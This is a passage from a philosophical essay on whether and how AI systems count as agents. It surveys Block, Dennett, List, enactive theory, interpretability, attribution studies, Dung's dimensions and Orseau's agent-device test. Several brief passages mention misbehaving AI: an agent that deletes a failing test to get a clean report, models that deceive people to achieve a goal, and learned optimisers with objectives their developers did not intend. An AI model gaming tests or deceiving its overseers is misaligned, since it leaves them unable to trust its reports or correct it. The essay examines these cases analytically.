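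Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Block found absurd. Pelczar defends the view that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain has the same beliefs, whatever happens in between, though he says the opposite view is dominant. So the argument depends on the judgment that the machine isn't thinking, which most people who understand how it works seem to share.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

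The list would have to be extremely long. Block considered an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ particles.

A follower of Dennett can point out that nobody can store every conversation. Anything that actually converses sensibly about rain must therefore use the same information about rain in conversations that nobody foresaw, and that is much of what we mean by having beliefs about rain. The look-up machine also fails in new situations. A list of hour-long conversations has no reply for the sixty-first minute, and a list compiled last year has no sensible reply to a question about this morning's news.

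Block answered that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, so the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. They could also prepare a list for any length of conversation fixed in advance, and people can't talk forever either. Few of us could keep talking for ninety years, and none for five hundred. Someone might object that people could go on indefinitely if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. But Block argued that to describe that ability, one has to distinguish the mechanism for language from those for memory and motivation, which already involves talking about what is inside.

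Block answered the objection about the list's size by saying that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute. He also suspected that a more modest machine might be feasible. Its programmers could restrict conversation to the 850 words of Basic English and use a branching tree to store each opening shared by several conversations only once. They could also aim only for ordinary human performance, which includes misreading questions and complaining about the test.

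Dennett replied to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, Dennett proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each step of the task multiplies the computing resources it needs. The look-up machine fails this condition. But Block pointed out that it is a condition on how the system works inside, so Dennett had conceded the principle. Block added that the condition is hard to state correctly. People may not meet it if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, because our brains may only delay the explosion for as long as we need. But if delaying it is enough, a cut-down version of the machine might qualify too.

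Block also described another machine, which need not cause a combinatorial explosion. It calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses those paths to work out what your fingers would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so it might run for a decade as easily as for an hour. Block thought this machine would not be thinking either, but he admitted he had not properly argued for this. The conclusion is much less obvious here than for the machine that uses a list of conversations.

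Block's machine counts against the claim that being an agent simply consists in being predictable, even though its list would be impossibly long. But because we will never meet such a machine, predictability is good evidence of agency in practice. Small versions of the machine do exist. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam is like this when the questions are repeated, and the obvious way to detect it is to change the questions.

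### Treating prediction as evidence

Christian List builds his account on this difference between evidence and definition. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity is not the same thing as the success of that explanation. Similarly, List thinks that if we can explain a system well by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, we have evidence that it really has them. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that somebody can drive but is not the ability itself. On this view, Block's machine is a case where the evidence is misleading, like a licence issued in error.

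List then owes an account of what the evidence is evidence for. To say when states such as beliefs and desires are in control of an action, he uses a test that he and the philosopher Peter Menzies developed for human beings. It forms part of his account of free will, which also requires that the agent have alternatives to choose from. A mental state is a "difference-making cause" of an action if two things are true:

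- If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
- If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would still have performed the action.

Suppose List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. If he had not intended to vote "yes", his arm would have stayed down. If he had had the same intention but been sitting in a different chair or feeling slightly more tired, his arm would still have gone up. So his intention makes the difference to whether his arm goes up. The exact state of his neurons does not, because he would still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently. When a doctor taps his knee, by contrast, his leg kicks regardless of what he intends.

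This resembles Dennett's argument about the stockbroker's order, but List applies the reasoning to the states that produce the behaviour. For an AI system, the test is whether its actions change systematically when its representations of the world or of its target change, and whether those representations sometimes explain its actions better than the steps of the algorithm do.

The look-up machine is an awkward case for this test. If you tell it that it is raining, it advises you to take an umbrella, which it would not otherwise have done, and it gives the same advice in many similar conversations. Its replies vary with the rain as a believer's would, but no single state inside it records that it is raining. The programmers wrote the advice into countless separate entries, and an engineer who wanted the machine to "think" the weather was dry would have to rewrite them all. To exclude the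 machine, List would have to add that a belief must be a single state that the system can use in many different situations.

List is stricter than Dennett about simple systems. He thinks we should treat a system as a choice-making agent only where doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than a description that doesn't mention goals. He denies that this is true of a thermostat, or of a chess program that scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. The program seems to be choosing, but we can also describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board, and we can describe the thermostat as a switch.

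The chess program is a less clear-cut case. List mentions the objection that if we can state the rule only by referring to the scores, we haven't got rid of the goal. The other way to state it would be to give the reply to every possible position, and for the full game that is another table too big for anyone to write down. List also says that the agentive description is warranted when a system is so complex that no other explanation is practically feasible. But what is feasible depends on who is doing the explaining, and Nozick's Martians would find the other explanation easy. List can reply that the Martians merely have different evidence about the same fact. If he does, he should treat the chess program the same way and conclude only that we don't need to call it an agent, which leaves open whether it is one.

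### Searching over options

A more concrete proposal comes from AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designers did the optimising and the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues were worried that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Their definition is a natural candidate for what it is to have a goal, though they were defining optimisers and not agents in general.

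An ordinary chess program fits this account exactly, since it generates moves, scores the results and picks the best. Block's machine does not fit because, although it also searches, it looks for a string that matches the conversation so far rather than one that does well on an objective.

The hard cases are systems that reach a goal without searching. Programmers have worked out the result of every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. A program that uses such a table always wins a winning ending, although it considers no lines of play. Another program might find the same moves by searching. We can predict both equally well from the intentional stance, since both will play to win, but only the one that searches is an optimiser.

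That verdict is easier to defend than it looks, because a change in the rules affects the two programs differently. Suppose stalemate now counts as a win. A programmer can change one line in the searching program's objective, and it will start to aim for stalemate. The table is now useless in many positions, and somebody has to work it out again. So knowing whether a system searches helps us predict how it would behave in situations that nobody prepared it for, which is why Hubinger and colleagues cared about the distinction.

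Agency in general does not require internal search, though. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road does not compare braking with the alternatives, but he still brakes in order to avoid hitting her. List's account allows for this, since it counts anything from slow deliberation to instinct as evaluating options. Search may also not be enough for agency. A program that finds the most compact way to pack boxes into a lorry searches through arrangements and scores them, but it may represent nothing except the sizes of the boxes and the lorry, and few people would say that it wants anything. Internal search is better regarded as one powerful way of pursuing a goal, much as Dennett's Popperian creatures do when they try out actions in their heads.

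### Having something at stake

The packing program seems to lack any stake in the result. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) treat having a stake as central to agency. They begin with the difference between reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, and being blown towards it by the wind, which is only an event. They draw on "embodied" and "enactive" theories, which explain the mind through the way living bodies maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium would not count as an optimiser, because it doesn't search over plans. The chess program would count as one, but on their account it is not an agent.

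They set three conditions for agency, which they call individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry, and they apply each of them to language models.

Individuality means that the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its environment. The bacterium's metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane around it. A language model depends on people to build it and keep it running. Barandiaran and Almendros found it hard to say what the "system" would be, since the candidates include the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. The model's own activities don't shape it either. After training, a conversation doesn't change the model, and the only record of it is the text, which goes back in as input. They compare the model to the hero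 of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to rely on notes and photographs. They conclude that language models fail this condition.

Normativity means that the system generates its own standards of success and failure. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models fail this condition too. Developers set a model's standards by choosing a measure of error and training the model to reduce it, and nothing threatens the model if it gets an answer wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that a model often finds the mistakes in its answer when asked but never notices them unprompted. This is the weakest part of their case because, as they report, developers now often build planning and self-checking into models. Their main point still holds, since the developers supplied the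 standards for the checking as well.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its interactions with the environment. A hospital patient may benefit from a nurse's care, but he is not acting when he receives it. A language model produces output only after it is prompted, which they compare to rolling downhill. They think it fails this condition only partly, because it takes its own output as new input, and engineers can add memory, tools and instructions to plan. The model therefore partly changes the conditions that determine its next output. What the industry calls an AI agent comes closer to meeting the condition than a plain chatbot does.

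Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks" rather than an autonomous agent. They accept that the answer depends on one's starting theory. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, they say, language models can comfortably count as agents.

Each of their conditions is open to question. List doesn't think waiting for a prompt counts against a system, and he compares a system on standby to a hibernating animal. People also get many of their goals from evolution and from their parents, so coming from outside can't be enough to disqualify a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that a person makes goals her own by living by them. A philosopher who struggles to write a good paper, for example, is maintaining a network of habits that makes her a philosopher. This answer also helps explain the case of a hunger striker, who acts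 against his body's needs but for the sake of the person he takes himself to be.

But if a network of habits can generate norms, agency may not require living cells. The three conditions don't clearly exclude software that learns continually from the results of its own actions, earns the money to pay for the computers it runs on, and stops running if it doesn't earn enough. Present language models fail the conditions because of how people build and run them, which could change.

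A system may also act on goals and beliefs without meeting this account's requirements. List describes a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. The drone might have nothing at stake and no standards of its own, in which case Barandiaran and Almendros would call it an automaton. A smuggler who wanted to get past it would still have to work out what it could detect and what it was trying to prevent. The self-maintenance account offers a demanding test of whether a system has purposes of its own, but it does not show that a system without them can't pursue a target.

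### Why inner states need behaviour to interpret them

Settling these questions by looking inside a system requires being able to recognise a belief or a goal there. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this requires studying how the system behaves in many different contexts. They criticise a common method in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Researchers list the features that a belief should have, look for an internal state with those features and, if they find one, conclude that the model has beliefs.

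Their main example is a tool called a probe. Researchers feed a language model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and record the activity in one of its layers. They then train a second, smaller network to tell from this activity alone whether each sentence is true. If it succeeds with new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. But the probe may have picked up something that usually goes along with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. One probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, although later work has overcome many of the early problems.

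Even if a perfect probe found an internal state that guides behaviour in many areas, that state might not be a belief, because people often act on things they do not believe. An engineer may treat a bridge as too weak for lorries because a mistake would be disastrous, while thinking that it would probably hold. Philosophers call this "acceptance". We tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs should respond to new evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, while acceptances shift with the stakes. Friedman and Duede think that present probes are far too coarse to detect this difference.

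Friedman and Duede make the same point about intentions. In one experiment, a language model writing a rhyming couplet had settled on "hat" as the last word, but "cat" still influenced what it wrote. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model was not really committed to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people keep a plan B in mind and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. The finding could therefore indicate either a weak intention or a prudent one.

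Neuroscientists have run into this problem with animals. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field and sensing how objects distort it. Researchers had been studying how the fish respond to electrical signals across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, and that prey affects just a small area of the body. When they tried signals confined to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

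Suppose engineers study the AI agent that deleted a failing test and find that an internal state is active whenever it deletes a test. That state might be the goal of getting a clean report or the belief that the test is faulty, and the engineers could not tell which from a recording of the model's internal activity alone. But they could give the agent good evidence that the test is sound. If it then stops deleting the test, the state looks more like a belief. If it keeps deleting the test, or finds another way to get a clean report, the state looks more like a goal.

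Friedman and Duede expect interpretability to produce important results, though not to provide most of the explanation, and they would mostly rather set aside the question of whether language models have mental states. Their argument is about how we could find out what an inner state is, so it doesn't contradict Block's argument that the inner workings matter. It could be true both that we need behaviour to tell what a state represents and that we need to look inside to check that the system isn't reading from a list.

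In practice, the two sides therefore recommend much the same investigation. Dennett already thought that we identify representations by what they do in a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts, and his reply to Block put a condition on the system's inner workings. List needs behavioural evidence to show that an inner state makes a difference. Both would vary what a system has been told and what it can do, then check whether the same inner states play the same role each time.

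They would still disagree about Ella, whose two interpreters predict her behaviour equally well but differ about what she believes. A realist expects something in her head to make one of them right. Friedman and Duede's argument does not refute the realist, but it weakens the appeal to her brain. To use her brain to choose between the two interpretations, we would first have to work out which of its states were which beliefs. We would need to rely on her behaviour for that, and both interpretations fit her behaviour equally well.

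## The view that agency is something people attribute

If we can't determine what Ella believes from her behaviour or her brain, it may be more useful to study the people who interpret her. Some sociologists and anthropologists study agency in general this way. They ask when people treat something as an agent and what happens when they do, and set aside whether it really is one. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, argued that agency is a social status, a kind of licence to act that people grant to some things but not others.

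Many statuses exist only because people attribute them. A woman is the treasurer of a tennis club because the members elected her and let her sign the cheques, and if they all stopped treating her as treasurer, she would no longer be one. Examining her brain would not reveal that she holds the post. If agency is like this, Dennett and Block were both wrong to look for it in the system itself.

### Agency as a social licence

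In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) used this idea to criticise how AI researchers talk about agents. They compared six influential definitions from the 1990s and found that five treated agency as something a system has by itself. In their textbook, for example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The exception was the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems made of many interacting programs. He thought that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its relations with other agents, including the expectation that it will return a favour.

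Timaite and Castelle think the usual definitions of agency leave out half of it. They borrow a fuller account from the linguistic anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame what an agent does, recognise its right or duty to do it, and can ask it for reasons. Since accountability requires other people, Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency can't be a property of an individual. They compare a person who walks, a person who drives a car, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car designed by a company. Control and accountability for an accident are divided differently in each case, which is why people argue about who should be held accountable when a self-driving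 car crashes.

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from grammar. In certain languages, speakers mark the word for "boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". In Samoan, this marking can offer clues about whom a speaker regards as an agent. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn concluded that researchers should study how people understand agency in particular times and places, and stop treating it as a measurable quantity.

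Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame the agent when it fails, expect it to answer for what it did, or give it a present and expect one back. They think that as long as such questions sound absurd, the products have little agency in the sense that matters, though this could change if people or the law began to hold the products to account. They also suspect that companies have an interest in calling their products agents, because it moves blame away from the company.

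This is a good argument that accountability is social, but it doesn't show that acting on goals and beliefs is social too. A farmer who loses hens to a fox doesn't ask the fox for its reasons, and nobody has authorized the fox to act. The farmer still has to work out what the fox wants and what it has learned about his fence.

Flexibility is also a problem for the view, because whether something can foresee other people's reactions doesn't depend on whether anyone credits it with foresight. Timaite and Castelle find current language models lacking in both flexibility and accountability. One of their reasons is that the models work with relations between words and have little access to the things the words refer to. That claim is about the models, so its truth doesn't depend on whether users feel that a model is an agent.

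Timaite and Castelle make a similar argument about experiments in which researchers tell a language model to pursue a goal and then find that it deceives people to achieve it. They say the researchers already treated the model as an agent by giving it this instruction, so it is an agent only for the researchers. It's fair to object that the goal came from the instruction, but the instruction doesn't guarantee the deception. A model might have responded with nonsense or revealed the plan, and the researchers' opinion of it would not have changed that.

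### What people see in shapes, robots, companies and chatbots

Psychologists have studied attribution since at least 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple moving shapes, such as triangles and circles. Viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the experiment in a review of anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human qualities to things that aren't human. The review also describes Justin Barrett's suggestion that people may have evolved to see agents too often because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush.

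People are less eager to attribute mental states to robots. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked 106 Italian speakers about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each of the 34 items showed three photographs of the robot in an everyday situation, with one explanation that mentioned mental states and another that mentioned only mechanism. Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots* gives such a pair from a related study: "iCub was trying to cheat" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic).

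The average was 40.7, slightly on the mechanistic side. The robot and its facial expression were the same in every scenario, but the scenario averages ranged from about 10 to about 78. Of the 89 participants with no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above, and their individual answers tended towards the ends of the scale.

Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a robot. Their statistical test was undemanding, because it compared the average score with 0, which was possible only if every participant had pushed every slider all the way to the mechanistic end. The participants also chose between two prewritten explanations, so the study can't show how many would have thought of a mental one themselves. Marchesi and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory human comparison either, because mechanistic explanations such as the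 calibration of motors sound very odd when applied to a person. They do describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a human or a robot that baked a fantastic cake or burned one. People explained the human's and the robot's actions in much the same mental terms but were less confident about the robot.

The robot's behavior also matters. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* reports that iCub had this effect when it behaved like a person. In a machine-like version of the experiment, it only beeped while it watched videos with the participants, and it couldn't keep eye contact because the researchers had disabled its cameras. Engineers can easily make a robot keep eye contact without giving it any goals.

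The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences in which Acme believed, intended, wanted, knew or decided something averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences in which it had feelings or experiences, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz also asked, on a seven-point scale, whether Acme could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 1.8, compared with 5.6 for a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. They concluded that people will not attribute feelings to something made up of other agents.

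Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, offered a simpler explanation: a company can't do the things that normally show joy, such as smiling or laughing. They repeated the experiment with 51 students and found a similar gap. They then gave another 22 students sentences about behaviour. These students accepted that Acme could sue a rival or build a factory (6.2 to 6.7), but found it weird to say that it was eating a burrito or napping on a sofa (1.2 to 2.0). So people may not attribute feelings to companies simply because they know what companies can and can't do.

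One of Knobe and Prinz's results disappeared when Sytsma and Machery changed the wording of the sentences. People had rated "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" at 6.1 and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" at only 2.8, which suggested that the word "feeling" lowered the rating. But only the first sentence named what Acme regretted. When only the "feeling" sentence named it, that sentence scored slightly higher, 3.9 against 3.2, although the difference could have been due to chance.

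Other experimenters have found the same split between thought and feeling. Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* reports that people would say a robot that acted exactly like a human being believed triangles have three sides, but not that it felt happy when it got what it wanted. So people can attribute goals and beliefs to something without attributing consciousness to it. They may not even mean it seriously. Ratings of how natural a sentence sounds are weak evidence of what people believe, since "the sun is trying to come out" sounds natural even to people who don't think the sun has goals.

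Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024) ran an experiment with ChatGPT and then gave the participants a questionnaire. Timaite and Castelle report that the chatbot seemed like an agent to some participants but not to others. The tendency to read too much understanding into a program is called the ELIZA effect, after ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. Freire and colleagues think fluent language models make the effect stronger, because until recently almost everything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. The effect may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

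### Whether bias shows that there is no fact

People see fear in a triangle and disagree about ChatGPT, but these findings do not establish the sociologists' view that agency exists only in people's attributions. Inferring that view from them confuses three different claims: that the attributions are biased, that they depend on what the observer knows, and that there is nothing to agency beyond them.

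Heider and Simmel's animation is good evidence of bias, since the shapes had no goals and people described them as if they did. The robot study is much less clear. Marchesi and colleagues invented the scenarios, edited some of the photographs and tried to make both explanations equally plausible, so there was no true account of why the robot had acted, and nobody can say whether an average of 40.7 is too high or too low. People who feel that a chatbot is an agent are mistaken only if it isn't one, and a questionnaire about their impressions can't establish whether it is.

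In the robot study, participants with some experience of robots attributed less to them, scoring 36.7 against 41.5, but there were only 17 such participants and the difference was not statistically significant. That is too few people to show whether knowledge of robots makes a difference. There is better evidence that attribution depends on other things about the observer. Freire and colleagues describe work by Spatola and colleagues in which people's animistic beliefs, meaning beliefs that things have life or spirit, affected how they interpreted robots. Such beliefs were associated with ascribing more thought to robots among East Asian participants, and more emotion among Western participants.

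None of this supports the claim that attribution is all there is to agency. The experiments measured only what people attribute, and the results could have been the same whether or not there was a further fact about what is an agent. Similarly, people's guesses about how far away a mountain is vary with the weather and their experience of mountains, though the actual distance doesn't change. The evidence of bias even counts against the claim, because people can see too much agency in triangles only if the triangles have less of it than people think. If agency were only attribution, a triangle that everyone took to be fleeing would be an agent, and nobody would be mistaken.

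A sociologist can avoid this problem by dropping the word "bias" and saying only that people disagree. She can also say that a society may have rules about what counts as an agent, and that individuals can get these rules wrong, just as a newcomer can be wrong about who the treasurer is. This explains mistakes about who is accountable for something. The explanation is harder to apply to the farmer, because he could be wrong about what the fox will do even if everyone in his village agreed with him.

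### Dennett's reply

For Dennett, the success of the intentional stance is an objective matter, so whether an attribution is correct depends on more than what other people attribute. Suppose a woman tells Weizenbaum's program that her father is afraid of everybody. If she believes that the program understands her, she should expect it to be puzzled when she later calls him fearless. Someone who knows that it picks out keywords will correctly expect another stock question.

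The same test shows what is wrong with seeing fear in a triangle. A viewer who thinks the small triangle is running away may predict the next few seconds of the film well, but the triangle would not go around a ruler held across the screen in its path. Any success the viewer has comes from the goals of the people who made the film. Attributing a desire to a company does better on this test. If Acme wants to change its image, we can predict that it will try another campaign when the first one fails, which the sentence we started from did not tell us.

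The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon disappears with Weizenbaum's program but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance may just strengthen the illusion, and that the accuracy of language models can fall in long conversations. On Dennett's view, how long the impression lasts matters only if the predictions people base on it keep coming true. This test has limits, since Block's look-up machine would also pass it and Ella's two interpreters would predict equally well. But Dennett's view explains how an attribution that everyone shares could still be a bad one.

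The experiments so far provide little evidence about whether people take the intentional stance toward robots, because they mostly ask people to explain what a robot has done. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that somebody can ascribe desires to a machine without expecting it to act on them sensibly. A pedestrian may think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her and still not trust it to stop. She would choose the mentalistic explanation on a questionnaire, but she hasn't taken the intentional stance, which requires her to assume that the car is rational. Her behavior at the crossing would be better evidence. The owner of a robotic vacuum cleaner takes the stance when he sees its battery light come on, remembers that he left a bin in front of the charging station and moves the bin. A better experiment would ask people to predict what the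 robot will do next and then have the robot act.

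## Whether agency comes in degrees and how it could be measured

The intentional stance supports a few predictions about a robotic vacuum cleaner and many about a dog. The dog therefore seems to have more agency, but "more" could mean several things. Agency might have a threshold, so that a thing either has it or doesn't. It might lie on a single scale, like temperature. Or it might be a profile of several abilities, like fitness. If one person runs faster and another lifts heavier weights, we have to decide what the fitness is for before we can say which of them is fitter.

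### Threshold, scale and profile

Some accounts based on a system's internal workings set a threshold for agency. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, for example, a program either searches for options that score well on an objective or it doesn't. Systems that meet a threshold can still differ in degree, just as some people who pass a driving test drive much better than others. But the threshold is hard to place. Dennett's enriched thermostat gains its abilities one at a time, so any threshold would have to separate two thermostats that differ by a single sensor.

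Engineers grade self-driving cars by levels of automation, and according to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), many writers use the word "agenticness" to place systems along a spectrum. *Active Inference* (2026) criticises such levels for treating autonomy as one thing when it has several dimensions. For example, it isn't clear whether a car that can drive anywhere in a single city without help should get a higher or lower level than one that can manage any motorway in the country but needs a driver ready to take over.

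*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists four characteristics that go with increasing agency, especially in combination, instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. They are how little operators have to specify about how to reach a goal, how directly the system affects the world, how far it acts as if it had a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. The paper gives no rule for combining the four into a single score, so the list can't be used to rank two systems by overall agency when each is higher on a different characteristic.

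### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) develops a detailed profile account, which describes a system's agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (direct impact on the world), long-term planning and acting for reasons.

Minimal goal-directedness is close to Dennett's test. A system has it if it reaches certain states from many different situations and restores them when something disturbs them, so that attributing goals to it helps us predict or understand it. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, and we gain nothing by saying that it wants to get its sums right. The higher level requires a system to represent how good various outcomes are separately from which actions lead to them, and to choose its action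 by combining the two. A system that has only learned which action usually works best in a given situation is acting from habit, like a commuter who sets out to visit his sister on a Sunday and finds himself driving to the office.

A system is autonomous to the extent that it works without anyone's intervention. Animals and computer-controlled video game characters start moving by themselves, whereas ChatGPT does nothing until somebody types a prompt. Dung gives a high score only to systems that learn much of what they know and can acquire goals their designers didn't give them. A cat scores high because it picks up new preferences during its life.

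A system has more efficacy when it relies less on people to produce its effects. A language model that only produces text has none on Dung's account, since a person has to act on the text. A video-game character has a little, because it changes only a virtual world, and a robot that acts in the physical world without supervision has a lot.

A system begins to plan when it has learned that something can be worth having because it leads to something else. Reinforcement learning trains programs by rewarding them, and programs trained for the largest total reward learn to pass up a small reward now for a larger one later. Dung counts these programs, along with scrub jays, as minimal planners. He does not count wholly hard-wired behaviour as planning, even if it seems to prepare for something far in the future.

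Dung calls the last dimension intentionality, by which he means the capacity to act for reasons, not aboutness in general. He thinks a system has this capacity if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and if it has beliefs that it revises in light of evidence and can combine with one another and with different desires. Humans meet these conditions, and perhaps some intelligent animals do too. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways to qualify.

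One system clearly has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this test, a healthy adult has more agency than a bacterium. But the test can't rank a cat against a woman with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with her eyes. Unlike the cat, she can plan years ahead and think about whether her reasons are good, but she needs other people to carry out her decisions, while the cat can catch its own food. Dung doesn't assume that there must be an answer to which of them has more agency.

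*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a program that runs constantly in the background and does many calculations unsupervised, which gives it high autonomy but less agency than some programs that need more supervision. An example of the latter would be an assistant that can edit files and send e-mails but asks its user to approve each step.

We can always turn a profile into a single number by giving each dimension a weight, but the weights depend on the purpose. Someone worried that a program will cause damage before anyone notices will give a lot of weight to efficacy and autonomy. A philosopher asking whether the program can be held to its promises will care more about acting for reasons. Similarly, a threshold can require a certain score on one dimension or on all of them. So the three views conflict less than they seem to, as long as nobody claims that one set of weights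 or one threshold is correct for every purpose.

The scores themselves are harder to defend. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also draws up profiles, and it gives GPT-3.5 an intermediate score for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide. Dung would give it none. The two scores differ only in whether they credit the model with what its readers do next. Dung's rule has the odd result that a general who conquers a country entirely by giving orders gets no credit for the conquest, because other people carry the orders out.

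*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agency, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates how firmly a system holds to a purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate its goal, but people can easily divert it, and at level 4 it "sustains endogenous, self-directed agency across contexts". The levels rank systems but don't show how far apart they are. To decide whether a system shows self-directed agency, an assessor must also already know what agency is.

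### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) tried to avoid such judgements by turning Dennett's idea into a calculation. They record what a system does and ask whether it is easier to predict as an agent or as a device. They describe a device by a rule connecting its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal from which they work out what it will do. They present this as a contrast between the physical and the intentional stance and leave out the design stance, although a rule such as "turn right at a wall" looks more like a design-stance description than a physical one.

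There are many possible rules and many possible goals, so Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average over each family, which they call a mixture. Each hypothesis in the family has a weight, and the weights add up to one. Let D be the probability that the device mixture gives to exactly the outputs the system produced, and A the probability that the agent mixture gives to them:

D = the sum, over all devices, of (weight of the device × probability of these outputs from that device)

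A = the sum, over all agents, of (weight of the agent × probability of these outputs from that agent)

Before they look at the behaviour, they treat the two families as equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, then gives:

Probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Using an average prevents either side from winning just by having a hypothesis to fit every case. A family with a rule for every conceivable path has to spread its weight over all of them, so it can't give much probability to any one path.

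Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one cell at a time. Treated as a device, the triangle reacts only to its own last move and to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of some colour), which makes 24 possible situations. A rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion, not counting devices that sometimes depart from their rule. The device mixture initially gives each move a probability of 1/4 in every situation. If the triangle has turned right once in a situation, the mixture gives a right turn a probability of 2/5 the next time that situation occurs.

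If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons. The program works out the best moves toward each balloon from every cell. An agent usually makes a best move but sometimes makes a mistake, and the mixture averages over every possible rate of mistakes.

In one trial, the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues score each prediction by its negative log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed, so a lower score is better. The device mixture scores 18.16, which means it gave this exact path a probability of about one in 77 million. The agent mixture scores 11.31, or about one in 82,000. The odds are therefore about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. When the triangle runs in circles, the odds are hundreds of millions to one that it is a device.

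On a clumsier path, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when it could have taken 36. It scores 83.53 as a device and 72.04 as an agent, so the odds for agency are almost 100,000 to 1, far higher than for the perfect path. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours. The odds therefore measure how sure we can be that the agent description is the better one, not how much agency the triangle has. A biologist who watches a mouse for a day will be surer that it is an agent than one who watches for a minute, but the mouse has the same amount of agency in both cases.

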